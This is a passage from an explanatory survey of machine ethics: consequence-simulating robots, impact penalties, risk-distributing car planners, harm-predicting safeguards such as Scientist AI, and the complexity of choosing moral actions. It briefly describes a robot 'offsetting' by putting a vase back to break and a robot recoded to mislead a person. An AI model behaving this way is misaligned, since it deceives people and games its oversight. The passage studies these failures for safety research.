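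Another of their principles allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. Its verdict here depends on how the designer describes the cabinet. If the designer makes a broken cabinet the condition for giving the insulin, the damage is a means and the principle forbids the plan. If the designer lists broken glass and access to the insulin as separate effects of the same blow, only the access is a means, and the principle permits the plan. The same problem arose with the smart home's lights.

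A plan's value depends only on its final state, so an injection that put the resident in agony for an hour before she recovered would be rated as highly as a painless one. To make the agony count, the designer has to add a fact that becomes true during that hour and stays true afterwards. The utilitarian test also takes far more computation than simulating the plan, because it compares the plan's final state with every other reachable state.

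### Defending a choice afterwards

These plans always work as described, but robots also need a way to judge plans that might not. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) adapts a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggested judging a choice by imagining each way it might turn out and asking whether one could still defend it. For example, a person can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can reply that she had a good chance of something much better than an apple. She would have no such defence for taking the apple and giving up the chance of a holiday, so she should toss the coin.

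The program's input is a list of actions, the branches that each might lead to, and the probabilities and values involved. A branch of one action counts against a branch of another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did it turn out better?
2. Was its action also expected to be better at the time of the choice?

The program chooses the action whose undefeated branches have the highest total probability.

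In the test case, a student asks a university's automated library for help the night before a test. The library knows that all the other students have borrowed a particular book. Recommending it would help the student but misuse the other students' data. If the library recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so a recommendation gives a 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 chance of passing. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out that their data was misused.

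Passing is worth 1. Kolker and colleagues tried several values for the discovery:

| Value of the discovery | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring the book | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| −1 | 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| −5 | 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |

In the first two rows, a student who fails has a good complaint if the library ignored the book, but not if the library recommended it. Recommending the book had the higher expected value and could have turned out better.

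The program chooses the action with the higher expected value in every row. It always will if it uses only utilities on a single scale and there is no tie. The action with the highest expected value never loses a branch, because its answer to the second question is always no. Every other action loses at least one branch, because at least one of its branches turns out worse than some branch of the best action. In such cases, hypothetical retrospection lets the machine explain its choice but does not change it.

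The procedure makes more difference when the machine also has rules. Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing the students' data. Recommending the book breaks this rule in every branch, so all of its branches lose. Ignoring the book loses only in the branch where the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. That leaves it with the remaining 0.3, so the procedure selects it.

They also let a designer declare one kind of value immeasurably more important than another. If the discovery matters immeasurably more than passing, the library ignores the book, even if the chance of discovery is one in a billion. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which resembles Huemer's objection to absolute duties.

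The 2023 program receives all ten branches of the library case as input. Hansson advises finding branches by looking for the most probable developments that would be hardest to defend morally. This is good advice for a person, but a machine would first have to solve the relevance problem to follow it. Kolker and colleagues later combined the procedure with planning in the paper about Hal and the stolen insulin, where they also point out that the earlier version judges each branch only by its endpoint. The earlier version therefore has the same difficulty with temporary suffering as the plans above.

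### A lie that comes true

A formal system can also calculate the consequences of an action twice, once from what the agent believes and once from the facts. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Pablo's captors demand to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is with his family, but Ramon has gone to the cemetery.

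Pablo first lies that Ramon is in Madrid, which protects him. When pressed again, he says Ramon is in the cemetery. He means this as a lie too, but it happens to be true, and the captors find Ramon and kill him.

Consequentialism based on expected outcomes permits both lies, because Pablo had reason to expect each to protect Ramon. Consequentialism based on actual outcomes permits the first and forbids the second. It would also have permitted Pablo to betray Ramon by naming the family's house, since nobody would have found him there.

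The designers supply the rules for how the captors react to each answer, and the program uses them to work out the consequences. Those rules and the moral evaluation can be identical in both calculations, so the verdict on the second lie changes only because Pablo's situation model is wrong. A robot in Pablo's position could carry out only the calculation based on its beliefs.

*Accounting for Context* suggests that a machine which weighs several moral theories should give less weight to consequentialism when an action's later effects are more uncertain. It also suggests trusting a utilitarian obligation less if it was worked out for a simulated dilemma that left out an option available in the real one. The second suggestion seems sound, because all these systems compare only the actions on their list. The first is more doubtful. An expected value already accounts for uncertainty through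 its probabilities, so reducing consequentialism's weight as well makes sense only if those probabilities are themselves in doubt. Errors in them would also affect duties that require foresight.

### Penalties for effects nobody listed

None of the systems described so far gives any value to an effect that its designer forgot. Some researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to avoid this by penalising large changes of any kind. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability, which grows when an action makes it harder or impossible to reach situations that the robot could otherwise have reached. Breaking a vase makes every situation with that vase intact unreachable, so the robot receives a penalty even if nobody has specified that vases matter.

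Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related method, attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the robot's score for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

R is the agent's reward for its actual task. Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve extra goal i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

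A robot can cross a room by driving through a vase, for a reward of 1, or by going around it, for 0.8. One of its extra goals requires the vase. Its Q-value for that goal is 0.9 if it waits and 0 if it breaks the vase. With λ = 1, driving through the vase scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Going around leaves the robot's abilities unchanged and scores 0.8, so the robot takes that route. The extra goals don't have to express anything moral. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and this worked in small simulated worlds because breaking something tends to affect many goals at once.

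The choice of comparison can cause a failure known as offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. The penalty compares the present with a world in which the robot did nothing from the start. In that world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. After collecting its reward, the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, where it will break.

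The formula above avoids this by comparing each action with waiting at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, waiting leaves it intact, so the formula penalises putting it back. But the robot also loses a reason to undo its own side effects. If it unlocks the front door to take out the rubbish, waiting would leave the door unlocked, so it gets no credit for locking it again.

These penalties suit objects such as vases better than they suit people. They measure changes in the robot's abilities, not the resident's, so a robot that humiliated her might incur no penalty if it could still achieve all its extra goals. Curing her might change its abilities greatly and be penalised as heavily as injuring her. The designer does not have to list every harmful effect, but the robot must still foresee those effects, because the Q-values are predictions.

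### How much do these systems predict?

Jeremy makes no predictions, and neither does the 2023 program for hypothetical retrospection, which only combines the probabilities of branches that somebody has described. HERA, the event-calculus program, the plan checker and the model of Pablo's lies do make predictions, because they derive consequences that nobody entered directly. The plan checker could have saved Dennett's robot R1 if its designer had recorded that the bomb was on the wagon and that anything on a wagon moves with it. The program would then have worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb out of the room.

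It could do so because the designer had already chosen the few relevant facts and written down how they were connected. As with the oxygen concentrator, none of these four programs can find an effect that its rules leave out.

The same division shows up in what researchers can prove about such systems. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that tries to intercept people who are walking towards danger. One of its components chooses between two or three possible tasks, using labels that compare them under each of Asimov's laws. By testing this component with every possible combination of labels, they verified, for example, that it chose a task that broke the third law, which tells a robot to protect itself, only when every other task broke the first or second. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only what the component does with the labels, so it would still hold if the robot were wrong every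 time about where the person was walking.

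## What have robots that simulate consequences shown?

A robot that keeps people out of danger has to predict where they are heading, and it can do that with a simulator instead of a designer's list of effects. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tried this with a small wheeled robot. Every half second, their "consequence engine" simulated the consequences of each of about 30 possible movements, for the robot and for anyone nearby. The engine avoids the narrow frame problem because objects in a simulator stay where they are unless something moves them.

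### How the consequence engine works

The robot has an ordinary controller that can drive it around without any predictions. The consequence engine runs alongside this controller and affects only its choice of action. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The object tracker locates the robot, the people and the hazards, and sets up the simulator to match.
2. The simulator plays out one possible action, then goes back to the same starting point and plays out the next.
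3. The action evaluator scores how dangerous each simulated outcome is for the robot and for each person.
4. Once every action has its scores, the safety and ethical logic compares them.
5. The robot's own controller receives the weighted actions and selects one to carry out.

In *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, Winfield and Blackmore (2021) write that the simulator contains a model of the world, a model of the robot and an exact copy of the robot's controller. Because the controller is the same, the simulated robot reacts to a simulated wall as the real robot would react to a real wall.

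This machine has all four abilities on Gips's list. But its probabilities in the expected-value formula would all be 1, because the tracker outputs a single present situation and the simulator produces a single future for each action.

### A collision to prevent a fall

Winfield and colleagues explain the logic with an example in which a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions. A danger score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

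| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | **4** | robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls |

A robot that only protected itself would turn left or stand still. The safety and ethical logic first checks whether the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. If so, it picks the actions safest for the robot. Otherwise, it picks those least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot goes ahead and to the right, which leads to a collision (4) for both of them but prevents her from falling (10).

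Minimising total danger gives the same answer, since the collision totals 8 and the other actions total 10, 20 and 10. But if the collision would wreck the robot, raising its own score from 4 to 10, the total would be 14, and a robot that minimised total danger would stand still and let her fall. The rule would still have the robot save her, because the robot's safety matters under the rule only when nothing the robot does makes a difference to the person. The rule also has a small gap, because if two actions saved her equally well and one of them wrecked the robot, it would allow both.

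In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view that the robot implements consequentialist ethics in the limited sense that it can attend to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than that it chooses the right action all things considered.

### Thirty futures every half second

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine started a new cycle every 0.5 seconds. That left

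0.5 × 600 = 300 simulated seconds

per cycle. Winfield and colleagues chose to look 10 seconds ahead, so the robot could test 300 / 10 = 30 actions. In 10 seconds it could travel at most a metre.

Any improvement to the forecasts has to fit within the same 300 seconds. Looking 20 seconds ahead would leave time to simulate 15 actions. Simulating each action ten times with slight variations, to roughly estimate the probabilities, would leave time for three.

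The 30 actions were moves to the points of a 6 × 5 grid covering a square metre around the hole and the robot's destination. A grid over the whole arena would have required too many simulations. With so many actions, the researchers replaced the hand-written table with two formulas. One favoured points near the destination. The other was stronger and favoured points near anyone the simulation showed to be in danger.

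### One rescue, then two at once

In the experiments, other robots of the same type stood in for the people. They could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, which existed only in software and measured 60 cm on each side.

In the first trial, the rescuer was alone and had a destination beyond the hole. It steered around the hole every time. In the second trial, a walker headed straight for the hole. Every time, the rescuer left its route and drove at the walker, whose obstacle avoidance made it swerve away from the hole. The rescuer then continued to its destination.

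In the third trial, two walkers headed for the hole from the same distance. The rescuer saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%), including three (9%) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14.

In a typical failure, the engine detected the danger to both walkers in time, but the rescuer tried to reach both at once until it was too late to save either. It then turned round and drove to its destination. The engine's forecasts were good enough, but it scored the two rescues equally and kept no memory of its previous cycle, so nothing committed the robot to the walker it had started towards. A consequentialist should be indifferent between two equally good rescues but strongly prefer either one to saving neither walker.

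The successes were due to noise. The walkers never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one walker's danger a cycle earlier, and the rescuer set off towards that walker. If it got there quickly enough, it had time to rescue the other one too. The robot would probably have done better by choosing a walker at random and sticking to that choice, given how reliably it rescued a single walker. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics, not engineering.

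Prediction was much easier in this experiment than it would be in a house or on a street. The researchers had programmed the world model in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. An external tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the simulation ran on a laptop connected to the robot by WiFi. The engine also predicted that each walker would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. This was not quite true, but the engine's errors shrank as the rescuer got closer, and it restarted from fresh positions every half second, which let the robot correct mistakes if it still had time.

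Prediction gets harder when the other party is also predicting. Winfield and Blackmore describe an experiment in which two robots, each with its own consequence engine, approached each other and had to pass. Four times out of five, one robot changed direction first and they passed smoothly. In the remaining runs, both turned into each other's way at the same moment and sidestepped back and forth before getting past.

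### A humanoid robot with Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to humanoid robots and added orders. One robot had an "Ethical Layer", which simulated and evaluated up to five possible destinations about once a second. A slower robot played the person. The arena had two small tables, and the researchers told the first robot which one was dangerous.

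The robot guessed which table the person was going to from the direction of the person's gaze. It then considered going to either table or to one of three points on the person's path. For each option, it predicted how far from the danger everyone would end up. A final distance of d metres gave a safety score of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

which is 0.08 at the dangerous table itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the person's score was above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 cm, the robot ranked the option by its own safety and by whether it had followed orders. Otherwise, only the person's safety counted.

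The four experiments used the same program:

| Robot's starting goal | Order | Person | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous table | none | stands still | went to the safe table instead |
| dangerous table | go to the dangerous table | stands still | obeyed |
| safe table | none | walks to the dangerous table | blocked the person, then went to the safe table |
| safe table | go to the safe table | walks to the dangerous table | blocked the person, then carried out the order |

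These results match the order of Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival last. In the third experiment, the robot even came closer to the danger than the person did.

The model of the person consisted of four assumptions: the person walks straight to the goal, is less safe nearer the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot and likes to have orders followed. A real person might walk round the robot, which the simulation could not have predicted. Vanderelst and Winfield think a sufficiently detailed model of people may be the hardest part to build, but argue that it need only be as complex as the robot and its job.

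A robot can also predict by looking up the stored outcome of each action. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier version of the work, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) note that simulation takes more computation than this but can correctly predict outcomes in situations the robot has never met.

### What a proof can guarantee

Thirty-three runs are only a sample of what a robot might do, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program. They rewrote the consequence engine and placed it in a simplified world, a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two walkers had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

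They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They could not prove that no walker ever fell, because sometimes one did, but they proved that a walker never fell if the robot believed that the walker was in danger and that it had a safe path to that walker.

The condition about the path was hard to meet. One walker never fell into the hole, but the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until a walker had moved, and by then it had made its own first move. That move was always to the far corner, because that was the safe square nearest its destination, and it put the hole between the robot and the second walker. The move looked harmless at the time, but it ruled out a later rescue. Dennis and colleagues point out that their engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot foresee that an action will lead to a situation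 with only bad options.

They also tested the engine on its own by giving it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. Each action had 16 possible combinations, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action predicted to drop a person into the hole only if all the other actions were predicted to do the same. Like Dennis and Fisher's later proof about labels, this result would hold even if the simulator were always wrong.

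The verified version filters actions first by the person's safety and then by the robot's, which closes the gap in the original rule. But its strict priorities rule out sensible exceptions. For instance, it might be fine for a robot to pass a little too close to somebody to avoid its own destruction.

### Changing one line

Because the engine keeps prediction separate from evaluation, someone can replace its values without making its forecasts worse. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this with a guessing game. A person headed for one of two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The robot had this information. It could do nothing, go to either button or point at either button, and it predicted that the person would go wherever it pointed.

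For each option, the robot calculated how well the person would do, q(person), and how well it would do itself, q(robot). Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, give three ways of turning these into a single score, which differ by one line of code:

| Robot | Score | Person heads for the correct button | Person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q(person) | does nothing | points out the correct button |
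| Competitive | q(robot) | takes the correct button and blocks the person | takes the correct button |
| Aggressive | −q(person) | points to the wrong button | does nothing |

The aggressive robot gained nothing by this. It used its ability to predict the person's reaction only to make the person lose.

In the 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots and called for laws to prevent their misuse. In the published version (2018), they doubted whether it was wise to give safety-critical machines such as driverless cars any explicit ethics. A manufacturer could exploit its customers, a user could choose bad settings, and a hacker could turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons. They argue that a robot with explicit ethics is uniquely vulnerable because a few rules control so much of its behaviour.

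The experiment is good evidence that an accurate forecaster is dangerous if someone misuses it, but weaker evidence against giving robots explicit ethics. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid hitting them, so a hacker could use those predictions to hit them instead, even if the car's makers never mentioned ethics. If designers left out the evaluation of other people's safety, they would remove a protection, and most of the danger would remain.

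### Cars that distribute risk

The car planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe works much like the consequence engine. It generates many possible paths, predicts what each would mean for everyone on the road, picks one and plans again at the next time step. Unlike the consequence engine, it uses probabilities. The risk to a road user is

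R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm, from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where each of the others will probably go and how uncertain that is, and the planner works out p from this.

H depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

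where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist who is going the same way at 5, and who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The planner converts Δv into a probability of serious injury with a curve fitted to American crash records, and uses separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. It deliberately ignores age and sex.

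Say the car can overtake this cyclist either closely or by moving out towards an oncoming van. The probabilities and harms here are invented.

| Path | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Risk to van | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.02 × 0.01 = **0.0002** | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0 | 0.0102 |
| Close to the van | 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 | 0 | 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 | **0.009** |

A car that minimised only its own occupants' risk would pass close to the cyclist. A car that followed what Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle, minimising everyone's average risk, would move towards the van.

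Their planner adds three principles to this utilitarian one. The equality principle penalises differences between people's risks. The maximin principle penalises the worst possible harm to anyone, however improbable. If the chance of hitting the cyclist fell from 0.02 to 0.001, passing close to her would give the lower average risk, but passing close to the van would still be better under maximin, because hitting the cyclist would cause a harm of 0.5 and hitting the van a harm of 0.2. The responsibility principle partly discounts risks to people who brought them about, for example by breaking traffic rules. The planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only if it has no other option. With a limit of 0.005, the car would have to stay behind the cyclist.

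Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one and with one that ignored risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They gave all the ethical principles equal weight, except responsibility, which they left out. Judging by the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everybody. The car's own risk was similar with either planner, but the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower with the ethical one. The harm in simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, although harm to other road users was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

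Unlike real cyclists, the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Pedestrians may also be tempted to step out in front of a car they know to be considerate, which is one reason for the responsibility principle. The calculated p covers only uncertainty about where others will go, not the chance that the car's sensors have missed somebody. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a follow-up from 2026, proposes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user.

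### A separate predictor of harm

All these machines use their forecasts to choose the best action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a predictor that would estimate whether another machine's action would do harm, without choosing actions itself. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

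The estimate depends on how the predictor handles rival theories about the world. Suppose a care robot proposes to unplug an extension lead, and the threshold is 10% (an invented figure).

| What the lead powers | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| The fridge | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| The resident's oxygen | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The average probability of harm is 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.06 = 0.072, so a predictor that used the average would let the robot go ahead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest using the highest estimate of harm given by any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. For the oxygen theory, this fraction is 10%. With α = 0.05, the theory counts as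 plausible, so the estimate is 0.6 and the predictor blocks the action. With α = 0.2, the theory is excluded, so the estimate falls to 0.02 and the robot pulls the plug.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, with a small enough α, this cautious estimate is very unlikely to fall below the true probability of harm. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the predictor considers. If the predictor has theories about the lamp and the fridge but none in which the lead powers the oxygen, its caution will not help.

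They tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if it paid out too much. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died and won little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the player often died. Even a safeguard given the true probabilities allowed many deaths when the threshold was 10%, because the threshold limits the risk of each action but not the total risk over many actions. If each action has a 10% chance of killing the player, the chance of dying within 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

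A fixed threshold also ignores what happens if the machine does nothing. Suppose the resident has collapsed and there is a 12% chance that lifting her out of a smoky room will injure her. A predictor with a 10% threshold would block the rescue, though leaving her there is far more dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later design that addresses part of this problem by comparing the odds of harm with the odds if the system withholds its output. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that conceals harm in a coordinated way. The proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which may be most of the problem for a household robot.

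### Robots that learn their own simulators

Newer robots can learn a simulator from experience, so nobody has to program it in advance. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes DayDreamer, which used learned predictions to train real wheeled, four-legged and arm robots. Each robot compresses what its camera sees into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns how its actions change those numbers. These systems explicitly use their world models, whereas the theorems about general agents leave open whether an agent uses the one it has.

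Researchers have built safety filters on such models. *AnySafe* (2025) explains that a latent safety filter has one part that estimates how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid, and another that steers it away. Both parts learn from futures that the world model simulates. *AnySafe* lets a user show the robot a picture of what to avoid, without retraining the filter. The filter's task is simpler than that of Winfield's rescuer because it avoids failures without comparing harms to different people.

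According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), the learned model may wrongly predict that unsafe actions will be harmless, so the filter steps in too late. The paper proposes comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes, and making the filter more cautious when the two have recently disagreed. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) instead allows for prediction errors during planning, so that the chosen actions stay within the safety limits.

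A cautious filter can also stop the robot from doing anything useful. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) traces some of this excess caution to the latent state, the robot's compressed representation of its situation. If a safe situation and a dangerous one look alike in that representation, the filter has to refuse the same action in both. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one that adds a separate encoder that learns only from safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

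## How much computation does finding the best action take?

Winfield's rescue robot simulated about 30 single movements every half second. To compare every sequence of three movements, it would have to simulate 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 futures in the same time, which would require a computer 900 times faster. Sequences of five would require one 810,000 times faster.

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Stenseke introduces it with a salad bar. A customer who rates each of 30 ingredients and takes the ones she likes makes 30 judgements. But she may love both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes and hate them together, so to be sure of the best salad she has to judge every combination. There are 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 of these, and at one a second they would take her 34 years. Even at a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13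 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for the last figure, which is a slip.)

The first method takes a number of steps proportional to n, the number of ingredients. Growth like n, n² or n³ is polynomial, and computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. Growth like 2ⁿ, where each new ingredient doubles the work, is exponential. This definition of tractable is rough, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use.

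Some problems seem hard to solve even though a solution is easy to check. One example is deciding whether some subset of 60 invoices adds up to exactly £10,000. A clerk who is given the right invoices can check the sum in a minute, but finding them might mean trying a vast number of combinations. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked quickly, given a solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by December 2026.

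### When every outcome's value is free

Stenseke first assumes that the machine has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the moral value of anything the machine could do, so the machine doesn't have to predict consequences itself. To choose a single action, the machine queries the oracle about each one and keeps track of the best so far, so n actions take n queries.

A care robot can do more than one thing in an evening, though, and its actions interact. Lighting the gas heater and sealing the draughty window would each make the resident warmer, but together they could poison her. Order can matter as well. Walking her to the kitchen and then mopping the floor is safer than mopping first. If the robot can do each action at most once, these are the numbers of questions it has to ask:

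| Available actions | One action | Up to two, in order | Any set | Any set, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion questions a second, the last entry would take about 210 years.

No method can reduce these numbers if the values follow no pattern. Even after the robot has asked about 1,022 of the 1,023 sets, the remaining set might still be the best. This argument holds even if P = NP. If the value of each set were instead the sum of the values of its actions, ten questions would be enough.

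### A trolley without an oracle

Without the oracle, the machine has to work out the probabilities itself. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows running from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables: whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether at least two operators are on duty, whether they are stressed, whether a trolley runs away, whether somebody pulls the lever, and, for each of two groups of people, whether the trolley is heading for them. These variables have 256 possible combinations, but the network needs only 22 probabilities because most variables depend directly on only one or two others.

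Calculation is easy when the arrows form a chain. Say a holiday makes it 60% likely that the station is short of staff, and that a trolley runs away with probability 0.02 if it is and 0.001 if it isn't. On a holiday, the chance of a runaway trolley is

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0124

and each further link in the chain would add one more step like this.

Imagine a yard with 60 track switches, each set at random to left or right, and a long list of conditions such as "switch 3 is left, or switch 17 is right, or switch 40 is left". The trolley reaches the people only if the switches meet every condition. To tell whether the chance of a collision is above zero, a program has to determine whether any setting meets the whole list, which is an NP-hard problem. A Bayesian network can represent this yard compactly, so a program that could quickly calculate exact probabilities in any such network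 could also solve that problem quickly. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard.

Estimating a probability is also NP-hard in general, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. If just one setting leads to a collision, the probability of a collision is about one in a billion billion, and an estimate guaranteed to be within, say, 10% of the true figure must still distinguish this from zero. A robot could usually ignore such a small chance, but not if the collision has happened and it needs to work out how switch 3 was set. Then only the settings that lead to a collision matter.

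Making a plan adds work. In *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) studied how hard it is to test and find small plans when actions have uncertain effects. They found that the difficulty ranges from NP to PSPACE, depending on the version of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but possibly an exponential amount of time. The hardest of these, called PSPACE-complete, might remain intractable even if P equalled NP.

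### Fog on the track

Suppose fog covers the track. Each minute the operator can pull the lever, leave it or radio the driver, and afterwards a camera shows either a dark shape or nothing. A plan has to specify an action for everything the camera might show. There are 3 plans for one minute. There are 3³ = 27 for two minutes, because the plan needs a first action and then an action for each of the two things the camera might show. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 plans for three minutes, about 14 million for four, and about 618 trillion for five.

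A partially observable Markov decision process is the standard model of a machine that acts over time without seeing the full situation. Good methods for finding the best plan don't list every plan, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite.

With no final step, the problem is undecidable, according to a 2003 proof by Omid Madani and colleagues that Stenseke cites. No program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* also treats the unrestricted question of whether a good enough plan exists as undecidable when the agent cannot observe everything. An undecidable problem can still have many easy cases. For example, if the operator has a switch that stops every trolley safely, we can tell that pressing it is best without a general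 method.

A changing world makes the best action hard to find even when the machine has only a few options. Stenseke describes a kindergarten manager with fewer babysitters than children. While a babysitter watches one child, the others may be getting into mischief, and information about them goes out of date. A robot looking after several residents faces the same problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that this kind of problem is PSPACE-hard, and that it's just as hard to tell whether the best possible reward is above zero, so no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation.

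Reasoning about people who are also reasoning about the machine multiplies the computation again. If a robot considers four models of the other person at each of four levels of nested reasoning ("she thinks that I think..."), it may have to solve 4⁴ = 256 partially observable problems.

### Checking a plan that somebody else made

In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) compared three ways of evaluating actions. Hedonism took less computation than consequentialism or "deontologism", which fell into equivalent complexity classes.

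Lindner and colleagues got a different result for the action plans that their program checks. Under their deontological principle, the designer labels each action good, neutral or bad, and a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad. Checking this takes one look-up per action, so the time grows linearly with the length of the plan. Judging a plan by their utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, because the program has to check that no other plan would lead to a better outcome.

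Their proof turns any planning puzzle into a moral question. Suppose a robot can make the resident a cup of tea, worth 1, at any time. Fetching her glasses is worth another 1, but they are behind furniture that the robot can clear only by making the right moves in the right order. Under the utilitarian principle, it is permissible to make the tea and stop if and only if no sequence of moves reaches the glasses. A program that could always answer the moral question quickly could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

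Checking the principle based on Asimov's First Law is also PSPACE-complete, since it too compares the plan with every alternative. The do-no-harm principle only requires the program to consider skipping parts of the plan, but a 20-step plan has more than a million subsets of steps to skip. Checking this principle is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but ruling out every violation may take exponential time. Checking the doctrine of double effect is also co-NP-complete.

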